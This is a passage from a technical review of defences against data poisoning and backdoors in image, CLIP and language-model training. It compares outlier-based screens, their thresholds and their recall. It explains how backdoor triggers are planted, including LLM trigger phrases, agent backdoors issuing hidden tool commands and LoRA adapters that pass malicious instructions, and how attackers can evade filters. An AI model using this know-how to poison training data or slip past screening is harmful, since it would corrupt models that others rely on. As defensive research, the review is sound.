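The average is an unusually loose threshold. The table compares it with three stricter ones for 6,000 images of one digit, 60 of which are poisoned. MNIST has about that many images per digit. The table assumes that the screen catches all 60 at every threshold and that each review takes ten seconds.

| Threshold flags | Clean images flagged | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
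| Half of clean images (the average) | 2,970 | 2% | 8.4 hours |
| The most unusual 10% | 594 | 9% | 1.8 hours |
| The most unusual 5% | 297 | 17% | 1 hour |
| The most unusual 1% | 59 | 50% | 20 minutes |

How much a stricter threshold lowers recall depends on the poisons. Paudice and colleagues tried the last three settings on their crude, conspicuous poisons and found almost no benefit from the looser ones, which drop more images. With a nearest-neighbour score and 20% poisoning, the classifier's error rate was 7.9% when the filter was set to drop a tenth of the genuine images and 7.0% when it was set to drop a hundredth. On unpoisoned data, the looser setting lowered accuracy by half a percentage point.

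Detecting subtler poisons requires a better score, which also allows a stricter threshold. In SCR, Yang and colleagues rebuild each image's representation as a weighted average of 30 clean images from the same class, then measure the remainder along a direction that many of the suspect images share. Their threshold, about 2.5 standard deviations above the average clean score, should flag 1% of clean images. On each of three datasets, average recall across attacks exceeded 99.5%, and the average false positive rate was below 2%.

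That low rate depended on a preliminary check that picks out suspicious classes. When Yang and colleagues skipped this check and applied the threshold to every class, the false positive rate rose to between 47% and 63%. The method fits its direction to the suspect images, so even clean suspect images score higher along it than the 30 reference images do. A threshold meant to flag 1% can flag half the dataset if the reference and suspect images aren't treated exactly the same way.

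Thresholds also don't carry over well from one class to another. In *BAAF*, McIntosh and Albu (2026) found that suitable thresholds for detectors of this kind differed so much between classes that no fixed value would work. Some defective pills in their data scored well inside the normal range, so no sensible threshold would catch them.

For future work, Smutny suggests choosing the faintest alteration that the screen must catch, then setting the threshold so that it misses none in a test set. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) uses a similar rule on tissue images, limiting the miss rate to 0.25% and then minimizing the false positive rate. Such rules need examples of what the detector must catch, and the guarantee covers only those examples. A hospital can collect images of damaged tissue, but a defender usually has no sample of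 the attacker's poisons.

### When reviews stop being cheap

Smutny defends the false alarms because each one leads only to a review or, at worst, the loss of a clean image, whereas a missed poison can change what the model does. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), which covers attackers who misuse a computer's built-in commands, reaches the same conclusion. Its models raised far more false alarms than expected, but it still recommends that analysts sift through them rather than risk missing an attack.

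The argument can be put in numbers. Let c be the cost of one review and M the cost of one missed poison. Suppose a looser threshold raises recall by Δr and the false positive rate by Δf, at a poisoning rate p. The extra reviews are worth their cost if

M/c > (Δf/Δr) × (1 − p)/p

If flagging half of the clean images instead of 1% raises recall from 60% to 100%, the change is worthwhile at a poisoning rate of 1% when catching one more poisoned image is worth more than about 120 reviews, or 20 minutes of work. At one poisoned image in 10,000, catching one more has to be worth more than about 12,000 reviews, or 34 hours. For a model that reads road signs, it is still worth 34 hours, so the case for flagging more images holds up better against rare poisons than the very low precision suggests.

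The formula assumes that reviewers recognise a poisoned image on sight. If they spot only one flagged poison in ten, a miss has to do ten times as much harm to justify the extra reviews, and if the alteration is invisible, those reviews are useless. The formula also treats every miss as equally harmful, although the 57 poisons left among the CIFAR-10 birds did no measurable harm.

A threshold at the average would flag 500,000 of a million images, which would take one person about 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks, to review. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still raise a false alarm on about one harmless event in a hundred, and argues that this is far too many. The false-alarm rate with a threshold at the average is about fifty times higher.

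A defender who can't review that many images will probably delete them, losing the less typical half of every class rather than a few seconds per image. In one comparison by Paudice and colleagues, a density-based filter left an error rate of 15.5% when set to drop a tenth of the genuine images and 7.9% when set to drop a hundredth, although results varied widely between runs.

A filter may also remove more clean examples from some sources than from others. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for captioned images, removed between 5% and 10% of the examples from clean single-source collections. When run on an equal mix of three such collections, it removed 20% of the examples overall but 41% of those from one collection.

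### Detectors that rarely raise a false alarm

Other detectors err in the opposite direction. Stein, Mahyari and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense*, compared four of them on CIFAR-10 and German traffic-sign images, at poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 15%. The table gives the range over all six settings.

| Detector | Recall | Precision |
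|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 65–89% | 96–100% |
| HOLMES | 36–83% | 97–100% |
| VisionGuard | 49–70% | 17–70% |
| DBOM (their own) | 96–99% | 98–99% |

Deep k-NN, which compares each image with its nearest neighbours, and HOLMES, which combines several detectors, almost never flagged a clean image. Nearly every flagged image is a poison, so a reviewer would waste little time on false alarms, but the poisons these methods miss might still harm the model. Stein and colleagues describe the recall of such methods as typically around 75–80%, though HOLMES caught only 36% of the poisons among the traffic signs at the lowest poisoning rate. If 2,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images were poisons, a recall of 80% would leave 500 in place, as many as Tran and colleagues used in their larger attacks.

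Like Smutny, Stein and colleagues consider a miss far more harmful than a few extra false alarms. DBOM seems to avoid the trade-off between the two, but it learns from labelled examples of the six triggers used in the test. It can recognise a known trigger on an unfamiliar kind of object, but it isn't designed to recognise unknown triggers, and Stein and colleagues haven't tested it on images altered with the fast gradient sign method. Its figures are also hard to reconcile. With 5% of the traffic-sign images poisoned, the reported recall and precision imply an accuracy of 99.9%, but the reported accuracy is 98.4%.

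### Beyond handwritten digits

MNIST suits one-class detectors unusually well because every digit is centred on a blank background, whereas the objects in CIFAR-10 appear in varied settings. *OCGAN* reports an average AUC for AnoGAN of 0.913 on MNIST and 0.618 on CIFAR-10. In both cases the task was to spot images from the wrong class. Progress since then has been modest. The best detector that Yamaç and colleagues compared in 2026 averaged 0.717 on CIFAR-10, and they used some known anomalies, which a defender might not have, to choose which version of each network to keep.

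With AUCs this low, even a very loose threshold misses many mislabelled images. If the scores of clean and mislabelled images follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold at the average clean score flags half of the clean images. It catches only about two thirds of the mislabelled ones at an AUC of 0.618, and about four fifths at 0.717.

The approach is also hard to scale up. Smutny reports no results for a detector that covers several classes, so a dataset with 1,000 classes would need 1,000 GANs and, at 1,000 training images each, a million verified images. A defender with that many verified images could train on those instead. Smutny intends the detector for a few high-value classes, such as stop signs, and recommends it only as a first layer in front of other methods. The experiments tested only one kind of alteration, and Smutny warns that the measured harm from missed poisons applies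 only to that kind.

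## Image-caption data from the web: one poisoned pair in ten thousand

Every screen described so far compares images that share a label. The largest image datasets have no labels, only pictures from the web, each paired with the text that appeared next to it on the page. Millions of such captions don't fall into a few classes, so a defender has to find another way to choose which images to compare each one with.

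Developers use these collections to train CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, and similar models. As *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) describes, CLIP consists of two neural networks: an image encoder, which turns a picture into a representation, and a text encoder, which does the same for a caption. Training takes a batch of image-caption pairs and adjusts both encoders so that each picture's representation moves closer to that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. To classify a picture afterwards, a user writes one caption for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and picks the caption whose representation is most similar to the picture's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the user gives the model no labelled examples of the classes.

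OpenAI assembled about 400 million image-caption pairs by searching for text that matched one of roughly 500,000 queries, with at most 20,000 pairs per query. It never released them, so most people who build models like OpenAI's use the open LAION collections, the largest of which has 5.85 billion pairs. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes raw web pairs as often extremely noisy, with mismatched captions, boilerplate, spam and duplicates. This noise makes poisoned pairs harder to detect, because many innocent pairs look wrong too.

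A backdoor attack on CLIP resembles the attack that used a white square on MNIST digits. The attacker pastes a small patch onto assorted photographs and pairs them with captions that mention, for example, a banana. The trained model then matches any picture with the patch to the banana caption.

### Why rare poisons stand alone

*Detect CLIP Backdoor Samples* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to find poisoned image-caption pairs. They tested it mainly on Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a collection of about three million pairs, but could download only 2.3 million because many of the web links had expired. Their lowest poisoning rate was 0.01%, or about 230 pairs, which earlier work had found to be enough to attack CLIP.

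The method starts by training a CLIP model on the suspect data. The patch predicts the caption so reliably that the model gives all the patched images similar representations, at some distance from those of the other images. Each poisoned image therefore has more than 200 close neighbours in the full dataset and doesn't look isolated.

But the detector looks for neighbours only within a random batch, not the full dataset. Suppose a batch holds 1,024 images and one of them is a poison. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the chance that the other 1,023 are all clean is 0.9999^1023, or about 90%. In that case, the other poisons are all outside the batch, so this one's nearest neighbours are distant clean images.

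The simplest score based on this idea is the distance from an image x to its k-th nearest neighbour in the batch, written d_k(x). Huang and colleagues illustrate it with k = 16. A poison then has a small d_16 only if the batch contains at least 16 other poisons, as expected at a poisoning rate of about 1.6%. In a controlled test, they raised the share of poisons in a batch from 0.1% to 12.5%. The distances for poisons shrank sharply, while those for clean images hardly changed.

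Rare poisons are therefore easier to find with this score, the reverse of what happened with the spectral score on CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues report that their detectors still work at poisoning rates of up to 10%. At that rate, the reasoning above would hold only if k were larger than about 100 in a batch of 1,024.

### From distance to density

Distance alone can mislead when some regions of the data are sparser than others. Product photographs of shoes may lie close together and street scenes far apart, so an ordinary street scene can have a larger d_k than a poisoned example near the shoes.

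The remedy is to compare an image's d_k with those of its neighbours. The simplified local outlier factor, or SLOF, does this with a ratio. In the notation of Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection*, the density around a point is 1/d_k, and SLOF is the average density around the neighbours divided by the density around the point. That works out as

SLOF_k(x) = (1/k) Σ d_k(x) / d_k(o),

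where the sum runs over the k nearest neighbours o of x. A score near 1 means that x lives in a neighbourhood about as crowded as those of its neighbours. A score well above 1 marks an outlier.

Take five images whose representations are single numbers, so that they lie on a line, and let k be 2.

| Image | Position | Two nearest neighbours | d₂ | SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | B, C | 2 | 2 |
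| B | 2 | A, C | 1 | 0.75 |
| C | 3 | B, D | 1 | 0.75 |
| D | 4 | C, B | 2 | 2 |
| Poison | 10 | D, C | 7 | 5.25 |

The poison's second-nearest neighbour is C, at a distance of 7. Its two neighbours have d₂ values of 2 and 1, so its score is the average of 7/2 and 7/1, or 5.25.

If we add four clean images at 100, 110, 120 and 130, their d₂ values are 20, 10, 10 and 20. These are all larger than the poison's 7, so a screen based on distance alone would flag all four before the poison. Their SLOF scores are 2, 0.75, 0.75 and 2, the same as for A to D, because multiplying every distance by ten leaves the ratios unchanged, so the poison is still the clear outlier by SLOF.

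With two more poisons at 10.1 and 10.2, this would no longer work. The three poisons would be one another's nearest neighbours, with scores of 1.5, 0.5 and 1.5, all lower than those of the harmless images A and D. This is why the random batch matters.

Anderberg and colleagues point out that SLOF does not account for dimension. Density is the number of points divided by the volume they occupy, and volume grows faster with radius in higher dimensions. If a point's neighbours are twice as far away as usual, the density is a quarter of the usual value in two dimensions but about a thousandth in ten. Their own score, DAO, estimates how many dimensions the data really have around each point from how quickly neighbours accumulate as the radius grows. For example, if doubling the radius takes in eight times as many points, the local dimension is three. DAO then raises each distance ratio to the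 power of the estimated dimension. Across more than 800 datasets, it significantly outperformed SLOF and two other standard scores.

### Nine attacks on CC3M

Huang and colleagues trained models with two image encoders, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of small squares). The table gives the AUC of the DAO score with each encoder. The last two columns show the attack success rate against the ResNet-50 model before and after the researchers deleted the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained from scratch.

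| Attack | Poisoning rate | AUC, ResNet-50 | AUC, ViT-B/16 | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% | 0.9986 | 0.9527 | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Patch, clean-label | 0.07% | 0.9706 | 0.7082 | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Photo filter ("Nashville") | 0.1% | 0.9962 | 0.9683 | 78.7% | 9.6% |
| Slight warping | 0.1% | 0.9985 | 0.9559 | 83.8% | 0.5% |
| Blended Hello Kitty | 0.1% | 0.9988 | 0.8450 | 75.9% | 0.6% |
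| Periodic pattern | 0.1% | 0.9969 | 0.9606 | 67.3% | 0.2% |
| Three triggers, one target | 0.1% | 0.9967 | 0.9661 | 79.5% | 0.6% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 0.1% | 0.9876 | 0.8681 | 74.7% | 15.0% |
| One chosen image, no trigger | 0.01% | 0.9996 | 0.9816 | 100.0% | 0.0% |

(The patch attack on the ViT-B/16 used a poisoning rate of 0.1%.)

With the ResNet-50, the poisons were such extreme outliers that the choice of formula hardly mattered. SLOF and DAO never differed by more than 0.0004, so DAO's correction for dimension gained nothing. Even an isolation forest, an older method that doesn't use neighbourhoods, reached at least 0.94 on every attack.

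The ViT-B/16 results are less consistent. Plain d_k beat DAO on five of the nine attacks, most clearly on the blended trigger, where d_k scored 0.9968. The lowest score, 0.71 for clean-label poisons, may be partly explained by the weakness of that attack, which succeeded only 19% of the time because the model had barely learned the trigger. Other experiments have linked weak attacks with poor detection, but some results in the same column don't fit that pattern. DAO detected the warping attack well even though it succeeded only 12% of the time, and did poorly on the blended trigger, which succeeded 96% of the time.

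Huang and colleagues suggest that, because the defender chooses the screening encoder, they can get around the problem by screening with a ResNet-50 even if the final model uses a different encoder.

The detection step took 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 GPUs, compared with 4.1 and 11.2 hours for two rival detectors on the same hardware. It is faster partly because it compares each image only with the others in its batch, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. The 15 minutes don't include training the CLIP model that supplies the representations, which took about 100 GPU-hours, or roughly a day on the same four GPUs. Retraining on the cleaned data takes about as long.

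### A thousand deletions per poison

An AUC of 0.9986 means that, on average, 0.14% of clean pairs score higher than a given poison. In a dataset of 2.3 million pairs with only 230 poisons, that puts about 3,200 clean pairs ahead of a typical poison, so the ranking is a poor list for human reviewers despite the high AUC.

The 10% cut removes about 230,000 pairs. If it catches every poisoned pair, precision is 0.1%, and the defender discards about 1,000 clean pairs for each poisoned one. Reviewing all the removed pairs at ten seconds each would take about 640 hours. For the patch trigger, a 1% cut was enough to stop the attack, which reduces the loss to about 100 clean pairs per poisoned pair, but the defender would need to know in advance that the attacker was using a patch.

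The AUC also gives a lower bound on the recall of the 10% cut. Any poison that survives the cut scores lower than roughly 10% of the clean pairs. The average poison scores lower than only 0.14% of them, so at most 1.4% of the poisons, or three out of 230, can have survived. By the same reasoning, up to 87 of the 2,300 photo-filter poisons could remain, and up to 285 of those in the attack with three triggers and several targets. Both of these attacks still partly worked after the cut. These counts are upper limits, not estimates. The clean-label attack could have kept more than 400 poisons, yet its success rate fell to zero.

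Deleting a tenth of the dataset did little harm to the model's ordinary performance. In the patch experiment, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 17.0% to 16.2%, and across all nine attacks the change ranged from a loss of one point to a gain of half a point. (The accuracy is low throughout because 2.3 million pairs are few for CLIP and ImageNet has 1,000 classes.)

Huang and colleagues attribute this to mismatched pairs they found among the outliers. When a website deletes a photograph, the link sometimes keeps working but leads to a placeholder such as "this image is no longer available". The dataset still has the old caption, so it pairs a description of a beach with a grey box. Such pairs teach the model nothing useful, and the detector finds them because they are unusual in the same way as poisoned pairs.

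That is probably part of the explanation, but accuracy might not have dropped anyway. A control experiment in *TraceGuard* deleted random pairs from a smaller sample of CC3M, and accuracy stayed at 58% on an easier test. Average accuracy over many classes is also a poor measure of performance on the rare subjects that filtering by outlier score tends to remove.

### 798 birthday cakes

The researchers also ran the detector on CC3M without adding any poisons and examined the top-ranked images. Besides the placeholders, they found 798 near-identical pictures with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These made up about 0.03% of the dataset and were more than three times as numerous as the poisons in the patch attack. A batch of 1,024 that contains one of these pictures would contain, on average, only about 0.3 others, so they looked as isolated as real poisons.

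Huang and colleagues suspected that the cakes had accidentally created a backdoor, so they searched for a pattern that would make a model match any picture with the cake caption. They stamped the pattern onto ImageNet test photographs and added the cake caption to the list of possible answers. Their own model matched 92% of the stamped photographs to the cake caption. A publicly available model from the OpenCLIP project, trained on a larger collection called CC12M, did so for about 99%.

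A search like this can sometimes find a pattern that fools a model with no backdoor, so the success rates alone don't prove that the cakes were responsible. Together with the 798 copies, though, they are good evidence. If so, the cakes would be an accidental trigger, like the tennis ball in ImageNet. Finding them is useful to a defender because somebody could exploit the rule whether or not anyone intended it. The cakes also show that a tight group of flagged images with the same caption isn't evidence of an attacker.

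### Looking for what the poisons share

The local-outlier scores judge one image at a time, so an attacker who knows this can try to make each poisoned pair look ordinary. But a small number of poisoned pairs can change a model only if they all push it in the same direction. *TraceGuard* (September 2026) starts from this requirement, which is harder for the attacker to avoid.

The paper puts this in a formula. Let J measure how strongly the trained model shows the behaviour the attacker wants, and let ΔJ be the increase in J that the poisons cause. To a first approximation,

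ΔJ = R + ε Σ I(z).

Here ε is the poisoning rate, and z is a pattern that several poisons share, such as a trigger or a phrase. I(z) is the combined influence of the poisons that carry z, and R covers everything the approximation leaves out. Suppose the attack needs an increase of at least κ and R is too small to supply it alone. If there are m patterns, at least one of them must then satisfy

I(z) ≥ (κ − |R|) / (εm).

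As ε shrinks, the right-hand side grows. Rare poisons therefore need a shared pattern with a stronger effect on the model.

A defender can't calculate I(z) without knowing which pairs are poisons, so the filter uses six proxy features, which it computes with a ready-made CLIP model that was not trained on the suspect data. One of them, neighbour support, is the average similarity between an image's caption and the captions of the images most similar to it. A patched photograph of a lorry with a banana caption has low support because its neighbours are other lorries with captions about lorries. A second feature repeats this in the opposite direction, from caption to image. Two more measure other disagreements between image neighbours and caption neighbours. The last two measure how often a pair's most common phrase recurs in the dataset, and how much better the caption would fit its image's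 neighbours if one phrase were removed.

The filter combines these features into five rankings and counts how many of them place each pair in the top 10%. It tries several cuts, from 1% to 70% of the dataset, and picks the one that best separates pairs with high counts from the rest without selecting too much of the dataset. Then it revises the selection. If the selected pairs share a phrase that is uncommon elsewhere, the filter can remove every pair with that phrase instead. Otherwise, it looks for a small group at the top of a ranking whose values are far above the next ones down.

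Much of the filter's accuracy comes from this revision. In one attack that uses an everyday concept as its trigger, the first selection flagged 13.5% of the poisoned pairs and 15.1% of the clean pairs. After the revision, the filter flagged every poisoned pair and no clean pairs.

The paper tests the filter on 19 attacks. Eight target CLIP-style training or image retrieval, nine target models that write text about images, and two come from earlier work on image encoders. The filter's average recall is 98.4%, with a false positive rate of 5.4%. The table compares it with three other filters. CLIPScore removes pairs whose image and caption don't match according to CLIP. VDC queries a larger model about each image and checks the answers against the text. The "local outliers" column shows the method of Huang and colleagues. Each cell gives recall, then the false positive rate.

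| Attack | CLIPScore | VDC | Local outliers | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97.4% / 4.6% | 98.4% / 31.0% | 4.8% / 5.0% | 100% / 4.5% |
| One chosen image | 100% / 4.8% | 32.0% / 31.0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 4.8% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.7% / 4.1% | 93.8% / 31.1% | 0% / 0% | 91.3% / 4.1% |
| BadCLIP++ | 26.3% / 4.9% | 89.7% / 31.0% | 6.3% / 4.9% | 100% / 4.7% |
| Shadowcast | 0% / 5.2% | 14.0% / 23.4% | 50.0% / 5.0% | 100% / 7.4% |
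| Average of all 19 | 36.5% / 4.6% | 46.9% / 23.0% | 7.4% / 3.8% | 98.4% / 5.4% |

CLIPScore, the simplest of the four, does very well on the attacks with blatantly wrong captions. It fails on Shadowcast, whose pairs look plausible.

Even the best averages in this table would give low precision on a dataset like the one Huang and colleagues used. If one pair in 10,000 is poisoned, a detector with 98.4% recall and a 5.4% false positive rate would remove about 550 clean pairs for each poisoned pair it catches.

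### Why the local-outlier detector failed in the rerun

A recall of 7.4% with a false positive rate of 3.8% is not much better than deleting pairs at random. Without Shadowcast, the averages fall to 5.0% and 3.7%. But the same detector came close to a perfect ranking in its original tests.

The choice of attacks explains some of the gap. Many of the 19 are far from the setting Huang and colleagues designed their method for. ToxicTextCLIP, for instance, poisons only the text, so the images may be normal. But the 19 also include the patch attack and the attack on one chosen image, for which the original AUCs were 0.9986 and 0.9996.

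The threshold doesn't explain the patch result either. In three of the 19 tests, the detector flagged nothing, which suggests a badly placed threshold or a failed run. In the patch test, however, it flagged 5% of the clean pairs and 4.8% of the poisons, so its ranking must have been close to random. By the same reasoning as for the 10% cut, a detector with an AUC of 0.9986 would have caught at least 97% of the poisons when flagging 5% of the clean pairs.

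The most likely remaining explanation is the encoder. In the original experiments, the representations came from a model trained on the poisoned data, which had learned to treat the patch as important. A model that has never seen the poisons won't have learned this, so it places a lorry with a small patch in the corner among the other lorries. *TraceGuard* reports using official code or recommended settings for the rival methods, but doesn't state which encoder supplied the representations for this one. Its own features come from a ready-made encoder, and the defender in its scenario filters the data before training anything.

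Some of its other measurements fit this explanation. With ready-made encoders, simple density scores detected at most 7% of the poisons in four representative attacks, at a threshold that flagged 5% of clean pairs. In a fifth attack, one of these scores detected 75%. However, the scores were based on neighbours from the whole dataset, where poisons can be neighbours of one another, so they don't directly test the batch method.

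Another possibility is that the patch test's sample of about 100,000 pairs was too small for a model trained on it to learn the trigger well enough to separate the poisons. Only a rerun with a known encoder would settle the question. Until then, a defender who wants to use local-outlier scores should follow the original recipe and train the scoring model on the suspect data.

The rerun also measured the patch attack's success after filtering, but these figures are hard to use. Attack success fell by 62.5 points after the local-outlier filter, which had removed 4.8% of the poisons, but by only 37.5 points after TraceGuard, which had removed all of them. Most of the changes reported for this attack are multiples of 12.5 points, which would be consistent with a test on only eight images.

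### Other encoders, fewer poisons, reworded captions

*TraceGuard* reports tests of its own weaknesses, and the most damaging one shows that recall depends heavily on the encoder. The 98.4% average comes from one version of OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-B/32. When the paper repeats the filtering with four other encoders and the same settings, the average recall over the 19 attacks, calculated from the paper's individual results, drops to between 28% and 72%.

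| Encoder | Average recall | Patch | BadCLIP++ | Shadowcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (default) | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 67% | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 72% | 100% | 1% | 3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 63% | 100% | 62% | 100% |
| SigLIP Base | 28% | 12% | 10% | 100% |

A defender would not know in advance which encoder makes a given attack detectable. The ideas behind the features are sound, but the settings seem to suit one encoder much better than the rest, so the headline figure is best read as the performance of settings and an encoder that are well matched.

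Rare poisons are a second weakness. When the researchers varied the share of BadCLIP++ poisons, the filter caught none of them at any of the four rates they tried between zero and 5%, although it deleted 10% of the data each time. This is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where the same attack made up only about 0.3% of the data (judging by the reported rates) and the filter caught every poison. Apparently, using a different sample of pairs can change the result from catching every poison to catching none. With concept-based poisons, the filter failed at a high rate instead, as recall fell from 100% at a poisoning rate of 10% to 3.4% at 20%.

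Attackers who know how the filter works can also evade it, though doing so often weakens the attack. The researchers let them reword the captions, adjust the images, or do both. With BadCLIP++, rewording alone left the filter's recall at 100%. Doing both with four alternative wordings cut recall to 1%, but it also cut the attack's success rate without filtering from 87% to 8%. This fits the theory, since hiding the shared pattern weakened the shared influence. A third attack combines an ordinary trigger word with faint changes to the image. Two alternative wordings lowered recall from 100% to 12.7% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. Without filtering, the attack was no weaker than before, although its success varied widely between training runs.

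High recall didn't always stop attacks that weren't designed to evade the filter. The filter caught 91.3% of the ToxicTextCLIP poisons, but the 8.7% it missed were enough for the attack to succeed 94.0% of the time, slightly more often than the 93.1% before filtering. In a separate control run, deleting only the poisons that the filter had detected left the success rate at 79%, while deleting every poison reduced it to 1.6%.

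Several attackers may also poison the same dataset. In two tests, the researchers mixed poisons from four attacks into 100,000 pairs. The filter caught at least 90% of the poisons from three of the attacks and almost none from the fourth, BadCLIP++. It selects a single suspicious group and doesn't merge it with others, because merging might include unrelated clean pairs. As a result, the filter can miss an attack with a different pattern.

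The filter always deletes some pairs, even from poison-free collections, because it uses the smallest cut, 1%, when no cut clearly separates the high counts. Agreement between features doesn't reliably protect clean pairs either. Among clean CC3M pairs that ranked in the top 10% on at least three of the six features, the filter removed 43%, compared with 5% of the collection as a whole.

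## How many missed images an attack needs

A screen that catches nearly every poison in a web-scale collection can still fail if the attack needs only a handful of poisoned images. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) made the first estimates of how many an attack on CLIP-style training needs. At the time, attacks that used correctly labelled poisons against ordinary classifiers typically had to poison about 1% of the training data, which would be four million pairs in OpenAI's collection.

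### Three images out of three million

In their targeted attack, the attacker picks one photograph and a wrong class for it, such as "basketball", searches the dataset for captions that contain the word, and adds several copies of the photograph, each with a different one of these captions. The captions have to vary because training can bring a picture and its caption together by moving the representation of either one, and the attacker wants the picture's representation to move. This is easier when many captions go with one picture.

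Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models on poisoned versions of CC3M and counted how often a model put the chosen photograph in the chosen class, out of 1,000 classes. With three poisons among three million pairs, this happened 40% of the time. With only 32 models, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way. The attack failed more often than it succeeded, although the paper's abstract presents three images as enough. On a collection of 15 million pairs, 15 poisons worked 20% of the time.

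A backdoor took about a hundred times as many poisoned images as a targeted attack. The trigger was a 16-by-16-pixel checkerboard in the corner of a 224-by-224 picture, covering less than 1% of its area. With 300 poisoned images (0.01% of the data), the attack succeeded about 50% of the time. The difference makes sense because a targeted attack only needs the model to memorise one picture, while a backdoor has to work on pictures outside the training data.

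These figures are five years old, and attackers have since become more efficient. In the CC3M tests of Huang and colleagues, a patch attack with the same 0.01% poisoning rate succeeded almost every time. *ToxicTextCLIP* attacked 24 chosen pictures at once in a sample of a million pairs, using 35 specially written captions for each. The attack worked on 23 of the 24, compared with 15 for an earlier method. Using more than 35 captions per picture brought no improvement.

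### From recall to residual poisons

Recall measures the share of poisons caught, but the success of an attack depends largely on how many stay in the data. If a screen catches each poison with probability r, independently of the others, it removes all m poisons with probability r^m. For three poisons and 90% recall, that is 0.9³, or 73%, so at least one poison survives in about a quarter of cases. For 100 poisons and 95% recall, it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. A 99% chance of removing all 100 would require 99.99% recall.

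The defender often doesn't need to remove every poison, though. The 57 poisons left among the CIFAR-10 birds did no measurable harm. The expected number of poisons left is (1 − r)m. In the example with 100 poisons, that is five, and more than ten would survive only about 1% of the time, so the screen is enough to stop an attack that needs 25.

The attacker can respond by planting more. If t poisons have to survive, the attacker needs to plant about t/(1 − r) of them, which is ten times t at 90% recall, 20 times at 95% and 100 times at 99%. A backdoor that needs 300 poisons would take 6,000 against a screen with 95% recall. That is a lot more work for someone who uploads pictures by hand, but it is still only 0.2% of three million pairs, and a data vendor could add them easily. (Planting more poisons also changes the recall. It helps the spectral score and hurts the scores that look for isolated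 images.)

### Poisons that survive together

The assumption of independence is usually wrong. Poisons from one attack tend to share a trigger, and a model that has learned the trigger represents them similarly. Carlini and Terzis measured the similarity between a backdoored model's representations of two pictures, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. Two ordinary pictures scored about 0.1 on average, and two with the checkerboard trigger scored 0.78. Outlier scores computed from such representations will also be similar, so most of the poisons tend to fall on the same side of the threshold. *TraceGuard*'s results on BadCLIP++ are consistent with this, since the filter caught every poison in one experiment and none in another.

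With 100 poisoned images per attack, a screen would also average 95% recall if it caught all 100 in 95% of attacks and none in the other 5%.

| | Independent detections | All or none |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of poisons left | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that at least 1 is left | 99.4% | 5% |
| Chance that at least 25 are left | Less than one in a billion | 5% |

So correlation helps the defender against an attack that needs one or two poisons and hurts against an attack that needs 25. Real screens fall somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between missing one poison and missing another, the number left has a standard deviation of

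√( m · r(1 − r) · (1 + (m − 1)ρ) )

The standard deviation of the number of missed poisons is about 2 when ρ is zero and about 15 when ρ is 0.5, although the average is five in both cases. Recall averaged over many attacks is therefore a poor predictor of how many poisons will be missed in a particular attack.

The 5% in the table also depends on the attacker picking an attack at random. Many filters are public, so an attacker can run one privately and choose a trigger that gets through.

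### Counts from text models

The largest experiments on the size of t concern text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack worked if the trained model produced gibberish after the phrase.

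The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 on every model size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the share fell about twentyfold without weakening the backdoor. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened an existing backdoor.

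*SilentCall* (2026) also found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisons rather than their share of the data, but with a different threshold. The paper's attack makes an AI agent issue hidden commands to its software tools when a trigger is present. In 161 training runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisons, even when poisons made up 49% of the data. Backdoors became common at about 1,000 poisons. Adding clean data therefore gave no protection against a fixed number of poisons.

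The threshold can also be much lower. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, poisoned adapters, which are small add-on files that change how an existing language model behaves. The adapter was supposed to recognise malicious instructions, and the trigger, a reference to a technical standard, made it let them through. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 546 clean training examples, attack success rose steeply:

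| Poisons | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0% |
| 10 | 2% |
| 15 | 31% |
| 20 | 73% |
| 25 | 100% |

Ten poisons had no visible effect, since the adapter trained without poisons also let 2% through. Between 18 and 22 poisons, the result depended heavily on which examples Lelle happened to poison. Near the threshold, the number of poisons that screening misses is therefore only a rough guide to the damage.

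Five poisoned images would be a bad general safety limit. On a larger, 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, five already gave 58% success. A smaller adapter on the original model reached only 53% with 25.

### Counts from image models

In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) used all 1.28 million ImageNet training images, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. They put a black square in the centre of some images and changed the labels of those images to one target class.

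| Poisons | Success, 16-by-16 square | Success, single pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 70.3% | 0.1% |
| 64 | 85.2% | 0.1% |
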